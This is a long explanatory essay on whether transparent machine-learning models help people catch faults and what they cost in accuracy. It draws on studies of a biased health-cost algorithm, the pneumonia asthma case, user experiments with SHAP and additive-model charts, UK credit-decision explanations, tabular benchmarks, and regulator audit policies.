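Many US health systems use software to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions, such as more nursing support and easier appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the scores and health records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital.

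The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. Giving equally sick patients equal access would have raised the Black share of this group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to it. Predicted costs therefore understated their need, even though race was not an input.

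Charts of the model would have looked reasonable, because more diagnoses and prescriptions lead to higher costs and a doctor would expect them to raise the score. The fault was the choice to predict cost, which the maker did not conceal. Anyone could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, but only a comparison with the health records could show how many patients the choice affected.

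The usual outcome test, comparing predicted costs with actual costs, would also have missed the fault, because the predictions were about right for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues caught it because they looked at health instead and had the data to measure it. Such data are often missing in medicine. "We almost never observe the thing that we really care about," Obermeyer told Discover, in *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data*. The team then worked with the maker on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

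### Is tested performance enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, that accuracy should matter more than explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and convincing theories of disease have supported treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that trust in a model should be based on careful testing for a specific use, and that preferring readable models could hurt patients if those models are less accurate. He also warns that people who can read a model may mistake its correlations for causes.

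In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Boris Babic and colleagues argue that after-the-fact explanations of opaque models give doctors a false sense of understanding, and that regulators should concentrate on evidence of safety and effectiveness, such as clinical trials. Their objection to these explanations does not apply to models that people can read directly.

Caruana takes the opposite view from London. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) argues that even a model built on data from a million patients, with a test AUC of 0.95, would be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

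The asthma case is difficult for London's position if "testing" means checking a model against old records. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same intensive care. A model that rated asthma as protective would therefore score better on them than one that rated it as dangerous. If an expert corrected the asthma chart, the AUC would probably fall slightly, so someone who chose models by AUC would reject the safer one.

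Records that include some outpatients still don't show how the hospitalized patients would have done at home. The second pneumonia dataset included people treated at home, and Cooper and colleagues used it in 2005 to estimate what would happen if doctors followed the neural network's recommendations. The network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, of whom five, or 1.3%, had a serious outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the researchers had to assume that they would have done equally well at home. Their projected national saving of almost $1.5 billion a year depended on the same assumption.

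London can reply that this was never an adequate test. Trials established that aspirin works in the patients who take it, whereas nobody had tried sending low-scoring pneumonia patients home. By that standard too, the network was not ready for use, whether or not anyone could understand it. Cooper and colleagues had proposed a suitable trial in 1997. Researchers would randomly choose which doctors got the model's advice, then compare how the two groups' patients did. This would be ethical, unlike randomly sending patients home. A later trial of this kind, which used a different mortality model and included 1,743 pneumonia patients, found that the advice reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

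A fault that affects a small group can go unnoticed even in a trial. Suppose that 8% of the patients in a trial of that size had asthma, and that half of those, about 70 people, had doctors with access to a faulty model. If the model's advice raised their risk of death from 3% to 9%, about four more of them would die. That would raise the death rate among all patients whose doctors had the model by roughly half a percentage point, which researchers could easily mistake for chance.

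Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, ask for both models that are readable by design and tests on patients from other institutions. The cases here support using both. Inspecting the sepsis model's weights or the cost model's charts would not have revealed how badly those models served patients, and no test on the old pneumonia records would have exposed the asthma effect. Someone who has seen the asthma chart can correct the model before a trial starts, or make sure the trial enrols enough patients with asthma to measure the harm.

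## Do people catch more mistakes when they can see how a model works?

The pneumonia project had doctors on its team, and the asthma rule contradicted something they knew well. Researchers test how well other people catch mistakes by planting one, varying how much of the model people can see, and counting how many notice it.

These experiments involve three skills that are easy to confuse: predicting the model's output for a new case, following good predictions while overriding bad ones, and finding a fault in the model or its data. A model that people can work through from start to finish, as in Lipton's first meaning of transparency, guarantees only that they can predict its output.

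### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, whom they recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The simpler version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area in square feet:

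$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{area}-260{,}000$$

One version of the model had six more inputs than the other, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only which inputs it used and what it predicted. Another group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The groups with a model also saw the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment, so they differed almost entirely in how the researchers presented the model.

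The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After practicing on ten apartments, they moved on to twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives it a price of $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 is for the bathrooms.

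People who saw the two-input formula predicted the model's output best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

Seeing the formula did not help people decide when to rely on the model. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants with the visible two-input model stayed no closer to its predictions than those with the hidden eight-input model did to theirs. Having a model made people more accurate, but the model alone was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to stay closer to its predictions.

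On the three-bathroom apartment, everyone with a model guessed too high, and people who could see the weights corrected the model less. The published test statistics imply that their estimates averaged about $37,000 closer to the model's $1.5 million than those of people who could not see the weights. The effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). The second experiment, with 750 people, divided all prices by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country. The gap was then about $6,700 on a prediction of roughly $150,000, or a third of a standard deviation.

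Results for the two-bathroom apartment were less consistent. Seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's prediction, but a later analysis found that it made their estimates less accurate. The actual price was $649,000, and people without a model came closer to it than people with one.

### Overload, anchoring or inattention

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who saw the model's formula corrected its mistake less. One is information overload. With weights and sums on the screen, people may not notice that the apartment has a strange layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. Participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's output before they estimated the price. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed well, so they started from a figure near $1.5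 million. Those who saw no weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower guess. If this is right, people who saw the formula corrected the mistake less partly because they were better at predicting the output.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

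$$\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction}-\text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. This measure again showed no significant difference between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. But people who saw the model's weights now corrected its predictions for the odd apartments as well as everyone else did. Making an estimate first gives people a different anchor and makes them look at the apartment before anything distracts them, and either effect could explain the improvement.

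The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tried to separate the causes. It used only the two-input model and no longer asked participants to guess the model's output. People who saw the formula still corrected the model less on two apartments with three bathrooms, by about a third of a standard deviation on each, so anchoring on their own guess of the output cannot be the whole cause. Half the participants also saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. The message improved people's corrections, and among those who saw it, the formula no longer made a significant difference.

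These results are good evidence that the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment, but weaker evidence that it overloaded them with information. If quantity were the problem, eight weights should have done much more harm than two. The earlier experiments, however, found no strong effect of the number of inputs on how well people corrected mistakes.

The red message also made the participants' task much easier by naming the feature that made the prediction wrong. To show such a message, a hospital or lender would first need a way to detect unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this. That might catch a strange combination of inputs, but it would be less useful against a shortcut, which can affect cases that look ordinary. It would be simpler to ask people for their own estimate before they see the model's, as in the third experiment.

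The researchers themselves used the formula to find the fault. They saw that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, and designed an apartment to exploit this. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. But they were looking for a weakness in the model, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee of a dollar or two. A model validator's situation is more like the researchers', while a loan officer's is more like the participants'.

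### Additive charts against SHAP plots

The house-price experiments tested built-in transparency but not post hoc explanation. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) compared the two, using people who build models for a living. Some participants got an additive model from the InterpretML package, with its charts. Others got SHAP plots of a model made of many decision trees. Both models predicted whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, with about equal accuracy.

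The researchers planted faults that data scientists had told them were common. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless developer might when filling in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at exactly 38. The researchers also gave federal employees three different job labels, included education twice in different forms, and sorted working hours into arbitrary bands.

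Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model while the researchers watched. Four questioned the spike at 38, three noticed the repeated education input, three questioned the bands of working hours, and one noticed the duplicate job labels. That makes 11 catches out of a possible 44, though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a catch. Yet the participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, on average. They did better when a question raised the problem more openly, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today.

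One participant with the additive model noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart showed the spike as clearly as another additive model's chart had shown the asthma effect, but few people have firm enough beliefs about the incomes of 38-year-olds to recognize the spike as a fault.

Eleven people are too few to compare the tools, so Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

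Users of the additive model read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, found the task less demanding and were more confident that they understood what they saw. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names were in the wrong places. However, neither the choice of tool nor the rearranged names significantly affected how ready people thought the model was for use, or how many expressed a suspicion about it. Only 18% of participants rated the model's readiness low, and another 14% were neutral. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores on any type of chart meant. People who had worked with machine learning for longer tended to rate the model's readiness lower.

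The researchers compared two software packages as well as two approaches, so better chart design could explain part of the additive model's advantage. Three of them, Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, had helped write the paper that introduced InterpretML.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, repeated the comparison with 119 practitioners and added a group that had no ready-made explanations. Two more groups had interactive dashboards that let them change a person's details and see how the prediction changed. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the census data and the model, such as which input could best be removed from the model and why it had misclassified a particular person.

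| Group | People | Correct answers | Average time | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 59% | 20 minutes | 4.2 |
| Additive model's charts | 24 | 44% | 4 minutes | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 42% | 5 minutes | 3.5 |
| Dashboard, additive model | 22 | 41% | 3 minutes | 4.5 |
| Dashboard, SHAP | 23 | 42% | 5 minutes | 4.7 |

Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so guessing would score 40% on average. The four groups with tools scored barely higher, though they weren't guessing. They often picked an answer that looked obvious on the chart but was wrong. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the additive model and SHAP.

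The group without ready-made explanations could still look inside its model. The researchers gave these participants code for measuring how important each input was, along with hints and a link to an explanation tool. Many read documentation and wrote their own code. They were producing their own post hoc explanations, so the experiment is better evidence against ready-made charts than against post hoc explanation in general. The questions also mostly tested whether people understood the model and could predict its output, which is a different skill from finding a fault.

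Both studies suggest that people who open a chart without a particular question in mind tend to accept what it shows. The additive model's charts were easier to read than SHAP's, but they did not lead to significantly better decisions in either study.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The study covered only after-the-fact explanations, since nobody can directly read the kind of image model it used.

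Each clinician saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one such model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

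About half the clinicians also saw a heat map, which marks the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For patients over 80, the map could give a clue to the bias by highlighting areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

| | Change in accuracy, no heat map | Change in accuracy, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

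The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73% without any model. The biased model lowered accuracy far more than the ordinary model raised it, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce that loss. Their estimated benefit was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have undone more than half of the loss or added to it.

Heat maps made little difference to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons in a study described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The surgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review found only eight studies of explanations in medical imaging that had a low risk of bias. In one of them, 118 people without medical expertise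 found explanations that showed an altered image more understandable, trustworthy and satisfying than two other kinds, but that doesn't show whether these people would have caught a wrong diagnosis.

Some studies that report a benefit from explanations cannot test whether they help people catch mistakes. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice. An explanation that made them follow every recommendation would therefore improve their accuracy as much as one that helped them judge which recommendations to follow.

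### Credit refusals that should have been challenged

In the largest and most recent of these experiments, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five credit decisions as if they were the applicant, and paid them for each correct answer. The study appears in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.

The researchers built a decision tree from real credit records to predict missed payments. Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three were mistaken refusals:

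- The lender's data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- The model relied on a single input, debt collection accounts, and did not take into account that the applicant earned £180,000 and used only 11% of their available credit.
- The model did not use relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

All participants saw the applicant's profile, but different groups saw different explanations. The first group saw all the data available to the model, with no account of how the model used it. The second saw only the inputs the model used, along with how important each one was and whether it helped or hurt. The third also saw the source of each input and the average for past applicants. The fourth saw everything the third did, plus the exact rule from the tree.

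| | All data | Inputs used | Inputs with context | Inputs, context and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| False debt collection account | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant information not used | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

The first column shows the percentage of correct judgements, and the other columns show differences from that percentage in percentage points. On the two correct decisions, all groups did about equally well, with at least 93% of judgements correct.

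The result is similar to that of the house-price experiments, but the effects are larger and depend on the kind of fault. A short list of the inputs helped people slightly when they could check an entry against a fact they knew. Congress had this sort of input error in mind when it required American lenders to give reasons. When the fault was in the model's reasoning, however, every explanation of that reasoning made people less likely to object.

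Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the rule. Adding it reduced correct judgements by 2 points for the false entry, 12 points for the reliance on one input and 5 points for the unused information. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the lender had followed it and gave less thought to whether it was a good rule. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not design the experiment to test it.

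Another possible explanation for the first group's advantage over the second is that its list reminded people of favourable facts the model had not used. Participants also had no way to verify that the last two refusals were mistaken. The researchers counted them as mistakes because they expected these applicants to keep up their payments, but participants had to rely on their own sense of who is creditworthy. A participant could reasonably have thought that a recent debt collection account outweighed a high salary.

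The experiment compares several descriptions of one transparent model, not a transparent model with an opaque one, and only the fourth group saw how the model worked. The second group's explanation resembled the output of a feature attribution, but the model was simple enough for the researchers to be sure the explanation was right. A lender with an opaque model would also have to work out whether the explanation matched what the model does.

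Participants preferred the explanations that helped them catch fewer mistakes. About 78% of those who saw the exact rule thought they had enough information, compared with 62% of those who saw only the data. Those who saw the rule were also slightly more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. A lender that chose an explanation by surveying its customers might well pick the one that helped them catch the fewest mistakes.

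## What does a transparent model cost in accuracy, and when is it worth paying?

Seeing how a model works helps some people catch some faults, so a firm may want to know what it would give up by using a model that people can read. Rudin disputes the usual view that such a model is less accurate when the data is tabular, meaning records in rows and columns, such as a lender's file of applicants. In slides for a talk, she claims that most methods, including models with few terms, are equally accurate on such data. Recent benchmarks mostly support her, though the loss in accuracy grows when the readable model also has to be short.

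### A readable entry in FICO's challenge

In 2018 FICO gave researchers a dataset and asked them to predict loan defaults and explain their predictions. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the entry from a team that included Rudin and others at Duke. The team decided against an opaque model because each of the 23 inputs already had a plain meaning, and they expected most methods to do about equally well on such data.

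Their model sorts the inputs into ten groups, each with one to four inputs. A group works like a small scorecard that produces its own probability of default, and a final step combines the ten probabilities:

$$r_k=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{j\in G_k}f_j(x_j)\Bigr),\qquad \text{risk}=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_{k=1}^{10}w_k r_k\Bigr)$$

Here $G_k$ is a group of inputs, $f_j$ is a step function that assigns points for one input, $w_k$ is the weight on a group, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. For example, one applicant whose "external risk estimate" is below 63 gets 1.799 points for it, and the group containing that input alone puts her risk at 81.9%. FICO wanted risk to move in only one direction for some inputs, so the team allowed no negative points in those step functions.

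In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), Chen and colleagues found that their model was as accurate as the other common machine-learning methods they tried. They averaged the results over five random splits of the data into training and test records. They also report that their entry won a recognition award from FICO.

FICO announced the competition's goal as models with "both high accuracy and explainability", which a readable model can meet. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* nevertheless says the team broke the rules, on the grounds that the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it. The judges scored the explanations on how useful they were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and on how long they took to go through. They did not test whether any entry exposed a fault.

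The challenge was also an easy case for a readable model because someone had already reduced each applicant's history to 23 meaningful inputs, and one of these, the external risk estimate, appears to be another model's score. A lender with hundreds of raw credit-bureau variables has more work to do to build a readable model.

### Why a simple model may be good enough

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class $\mathcal F$ whose error is within a margin $\theta$ of the lowest:

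$$R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

$\hat L(f)$ is a model's error rate on the training data, and $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest error rate. If $\hat f$ is wrong in 20% of training cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is wrong in 21% or fewer.

A large Rashomon set, the set of models with close to the best accuracy, is more likely to contain a simple model. Suppose every smooth risk curve has a ten-step staircase close to it. If the Rashomon set includes a smooth curve and everything close to it, the set also includes a ten-step staircase. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses this kind of reasoning to prove, under certain assumptions, that an accurate simple model exists without first having to find one.

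Semenova and colleagues argue that noisy outcomes lead developers to such models. Whether someone defaults next year depends partly on events that no credit file records, such as losing a job. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. Its error rate rises to

$$0.10\times0.80+0.90\times0.20=26\%$$

When a model's error rate rises from 10% to about 25%, the variance of its errors, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. Results on the training data then become a worse guide to new cases, and a flexible model is more likely to learn chance patterns. A developer who checks the model on separate data will notice this and switch to something simpler, such as shallower decision trees. Good models make up a larger share of a simpler class, as Semenova and colleagues found on 19 datasets and proved for decision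 trees under some assumptions. The developer therefore has a fair chance of finding an even simpler model that does as well.

A lender can't use this argument to find the simple model, and a margin of one percentage point may be worth a lot of money. The argument is also weaker where outcomes are less random, as Rudin acknowledges in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). But a simple model can sometimes work even when there is little noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of MNIST, a low-noise collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method performs well.

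A model in the Rashomon set can still be unsafe. A pneumonia model that rates asthma as protective would belong to the set, and the same model with its asthma chart corrected probably would too, because the correction affects few patients.

### What recent benchmarks found

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared six models on 24 real datasets from areas such as credit, health and marketing. The opaque models were LightGBM and XGBoost, which build large collections of trees. The others included the Explainable Boosting Machine (an additive model) and RuleFit, which extracts a short list of rules from trees. Krishnamoorthy also counted the parts a reviewer would have to inspect.

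| Model | Average AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 tree leaves |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.9080 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 tree leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 rules and terms |
| Krishnamoorthy's better model | 0.9002 | 140 patterns and terms |

The additive model trailed the best opaque model by only 0.0014, while the shorter models trailed by about 0.009. Krishnamoorthy was promoting a different model, so he had no obvious reason to favor the additive one. Table cells are easier to read than tree leaves, because a chart can show dozens of cells at a glance, while a single leaf means little without the rest. Even so, a model with over 2,000 cells is far larger than a scorecard that a loan officer could keep on a desk.

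Results on individual datasets can differ widely from these averages. On three small medical datasets, with between 155 and 768 patients, the better of Krishnamoorthy's two short models beat all the established models by 0.005 to 0.010. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons and found that neither type of model was consistently better on AUC or the other common measures. Additive models were particularly competitive on smaller datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they do worse when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs.

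The results of a larger test are slightly less favourable. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) ranked an additive model with pairwise terms against boosted trees and newer neural networks on 300 datasets. Without tuning its settings, they found that it came 11th of 29 at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. However, the model includes every possible pair of inputs. With FICO's 23 inputs, that would mean 253 pairwise charts, so its additive form doesn't make it easy to review.

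Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested the models on unfamiliar cases. They held out a connected region of each dataset, chosen to be hard to predict from the rest, and trained the models on the remaining data. Across 22 datasets, the additive model's $R^2$, the share of variation it explained, fell by an average of 0.25 less than LightGBM's. Two datasets account for much of that average, but the additive model had the smaller drop on 18 of the 22, and its median advantage was 0.12. A lender that expects future applicants to differ from past ones might therefore accept slightly lower accuracy on today's data.

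Krishnamoorthy's comparison leaves out the newer neural networks, so it may understate the accuracy gap between transparent models and the best opaque model. One of these networks, TabPFN, is pretrained on other data and has state-of-the-art accuracy on small and medium-sized datasets, according to *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026).

### When the loss is larger

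In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792, a gap about forty times the one between Krishnamoorthy's additive model and LightGBM. Applicants from a disadvantaged group received favourable decisions at 67% of other applicants' rate under the regression and 58% under the network. Adversarial debiasing, which one of FinRegLab's searches had also used, raised the network's figure to 84% and lowered its AUC to 0.765, so the debiased network was both fairer and more accurate than the regression. But a logistic regression is the most basic readable model, and an additive model might have closed much of the gap in AUC.

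In FinRegLab's tests, the gap between a logistic regression with 44 inputs and an XGBoost model with 652 was almost as large, at 0.051. Most of it may have come from the difference in the number of inputs. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) gave both kinds of model all 518 inputs from another set of US credit-card records. The logistic regression scored 0.863 and XGBoost 0.867. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a lender loses little accuracy by using a model that adds up effects, and more by leaving out inputs. Unfortunately, a formula with 518 weights is also too long for anyone to hold in mind.

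Companies that sell complex models claim a larger loss of accuracy. Zest AI, which sells machine-learning models to lenders and was one of the vendors in FinRegLab's tests, claims in *Model Explainability* (2025) that choosing a more interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy". It cites no benchmark for this claim and dismisses its opponents as "legacy players" and "a handful of academics".

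Some of its other arguments are stronger. A less accurate model lends to more people who cannot repay or refuses more people who would have, and both mistakes harm borrowers as well as the lender. Real scorecards often have dozens of inputs, many of them ratios, and lenders already use computers to work out the reasons for a refusal. Zest AI also reports that, in many cases, switching to its kind of model has raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% without more defaults. That figure comes from its own customers and compares new models with the ones they replaced, so it doesn't show what a well-built additive model would have achieved. FICO has the opposite commercial interest, because newer models could displace its established scores.

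### Restricting models or auditing them

A regulator might insist on a readable model, even if it is less accurate, to stop a lender from misusing a complex one. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess ask when requiring a readable model is better than allowing complex models and auditing them with a simple explanation. In their mathematical model, the lender wants the most accurate predictions, while the regulator also cares about something else, such as racial disparities or losses in a recession.

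Under the restriction, the lender may use only a linear formula with a few inputs, so the regulator can read the whole formula and dictate every weight. Under the audit, the lender may use any model, but the regulator fits a linear formula with a few inputs to the model's scores and requires that formula's weights to match the regulator's targets. The lender meets those targets and chooses everything else about the model freely.

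In one of the paper's examples, a home-equity credit line is a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. If the audit checks only how the model treats past defaults, the lender can keep counting the credit line in an applicant's favour.

Each policy leaves the regulator with a different loss. The restriction loses whatever part of the regulator's ideal model a short formula cannot express. The audit misses whatever part of the disagreement the audited inputs cannot express. So the audit is better when

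$$\min_\beta E\bigl[(f-f^{*}-x_A'\beta)^2\bigr]<\min_\beta E\bigl[(f^{*}-x_S'\beta)^2\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the lender's preferred model, $f^{*}$ is the regulator's, $x_A$ are the audited inputs and $x_S$ are the inputs the short formula may use.

Suppose the regulator's ideal scores vary by 100 units and a short formula can reproduce 70. Restricting the lender to that formula loses the other 30. If the lender's own model departs from the ideal by 20 units and the audited inputs account for 15, the audit leaves a loss of only 5 and is better. If the model departs by 60 units, spread over hundreds of inputs so that the audit still accounts for only 15, the audit leaves a loss of 45 and the restriction is better. A simple model is therefore better when the conflict of interest is large and an audit would miss most of its effect, or when a short formula loses little.

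If a hospital and a software vendor disagree about which patients matter most but agree on the best prediction for each patient, a fully flexible model can satisfy both, while a short formula forces them to compromise. The flexible model needs enough data to learn the right prediction for every patient.

The audit should also examine the inputs most closely related to the expected misconduct, even if other inputs explain the scores better overall. An audit for racial disparities should examine the inputs that best predict a person's race.

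### The test on credit records

Blattner and colleagues tried both policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. They approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The complex models were boosted trees with 518 inputs, and the simple ones were linear regressions with five.

| Model | Approval gap, majority over minority | Prediction error |
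|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 points | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.87 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, audit aimed at race | 0.04 points | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 points | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 point | 0.1142 |

The prediction error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the actual outcome. Both audits beat both simple models on both measures. But after the aimed audit, average predicted repayment still differed by 4.0 points between the groups, compared with 3.5 under the regulator's preferred simple model, so a different cut-off might have produced a larger approval gap.

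In a second test, the regulator worried about a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all repay in good times and all default in bad times. The audits again did better than the simple models in the recession, but the choice of which inputs to examine made little difference.

A five-input regression does not represent transparent models well. The same paper reports an error of 0.0959 for a linear model with all 518 inputs, close to the complex model's 0.0934. The researchers did not try an additive model of moderate size. They found similar results with ten and twenty inputs, but those simple models were still linear.

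A targeted audit also requires knowing what to look for. A regulator worried about race can choose inputs that test for it, but no one would have thought to check how the pneumonia models treated chest pain. For a known concern like approval gaps, the regulator could compare the model's decisions across groups directly, without an explanation.

Regulators can also wait for bad results and punish them. Blattner and colleagues point out that this is slow and makes it hard to distinguish a bad model from bad luck. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) see promise in rules that apply at an intermediate stage, because such rules are less rigid than those set in advance and less blunt than penalties for results.

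### A break-even calculation

A firm that has to choose can compare the yearly cost of lower accuracy, $C$, with the damage it expects a readable model to prevent. Let $p$ be the chance each year that the model has a serious hidden fault, $D$ the damage if nobody finds it, and $d_R$ and $d_O$ the chances of finding it in a readable and an opaque model. The readable model is worth its cost if

$$p\times D\times(d_R-d_O)>C$$

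The figures that follow are invented. A lender loses $2 million a year for every 0.01 of AUC it gives up. Each model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, which would cost $40 million. Finding the fault in time avoids the whole loss.

| Accuracy gap (AUC) | Yearly cost | Chance of detection, readable / opaque | Damage prevented per year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $1.0 million | 60% / 30% | $1.2 million | Readable |
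| 0.010 | $2.0 million | 60% / 30% | $1.2 million | Opaque |
| 0.005 | $1.0 million | 60% / 50% | $0.4 million | Opaque |
| 0.001 | $0.2 million | 60% / 50% | $0.4 million | Readable |

Either doubling the accuracy gap or reducing the detection advantage from 30 points to 10 reverses the first result. With a gap of 0.005, the lender breaks even at an advantage of 25 points. If the gap is only 0.001, as in Krishnamoorthy's benchmark, an advantage of 5 points is enough to break even.

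A lender can measure the accuracy gap by training both models on its own records. The transparent model's advantage in catching failures is much harder to estimate, and it may be negative. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, people who saw the exact rule caught fewer mistakes than people who saw only the data. So a lender that relies on applicants to spot faults in the model's reasoning should not assume a readable model will help. It has more reason to expect an advantage if validators with time and relevant knowledge will study the charts.

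Suppose the lender could also spend an extra $0.5 million a year on testing, which raises the chance of finding a fault in the opaque model from 30% to 50%. With a gap of 0.005, the opaque model then costs $2.5 million a year in testing and expected damage, while the readable one costs $2.6 million in lost accuracy and expected damage. But if the same tests raise detection in the readable model from 60% to 80%, its total cost, including testing, falls to $2.3 million, making it cheaper again.

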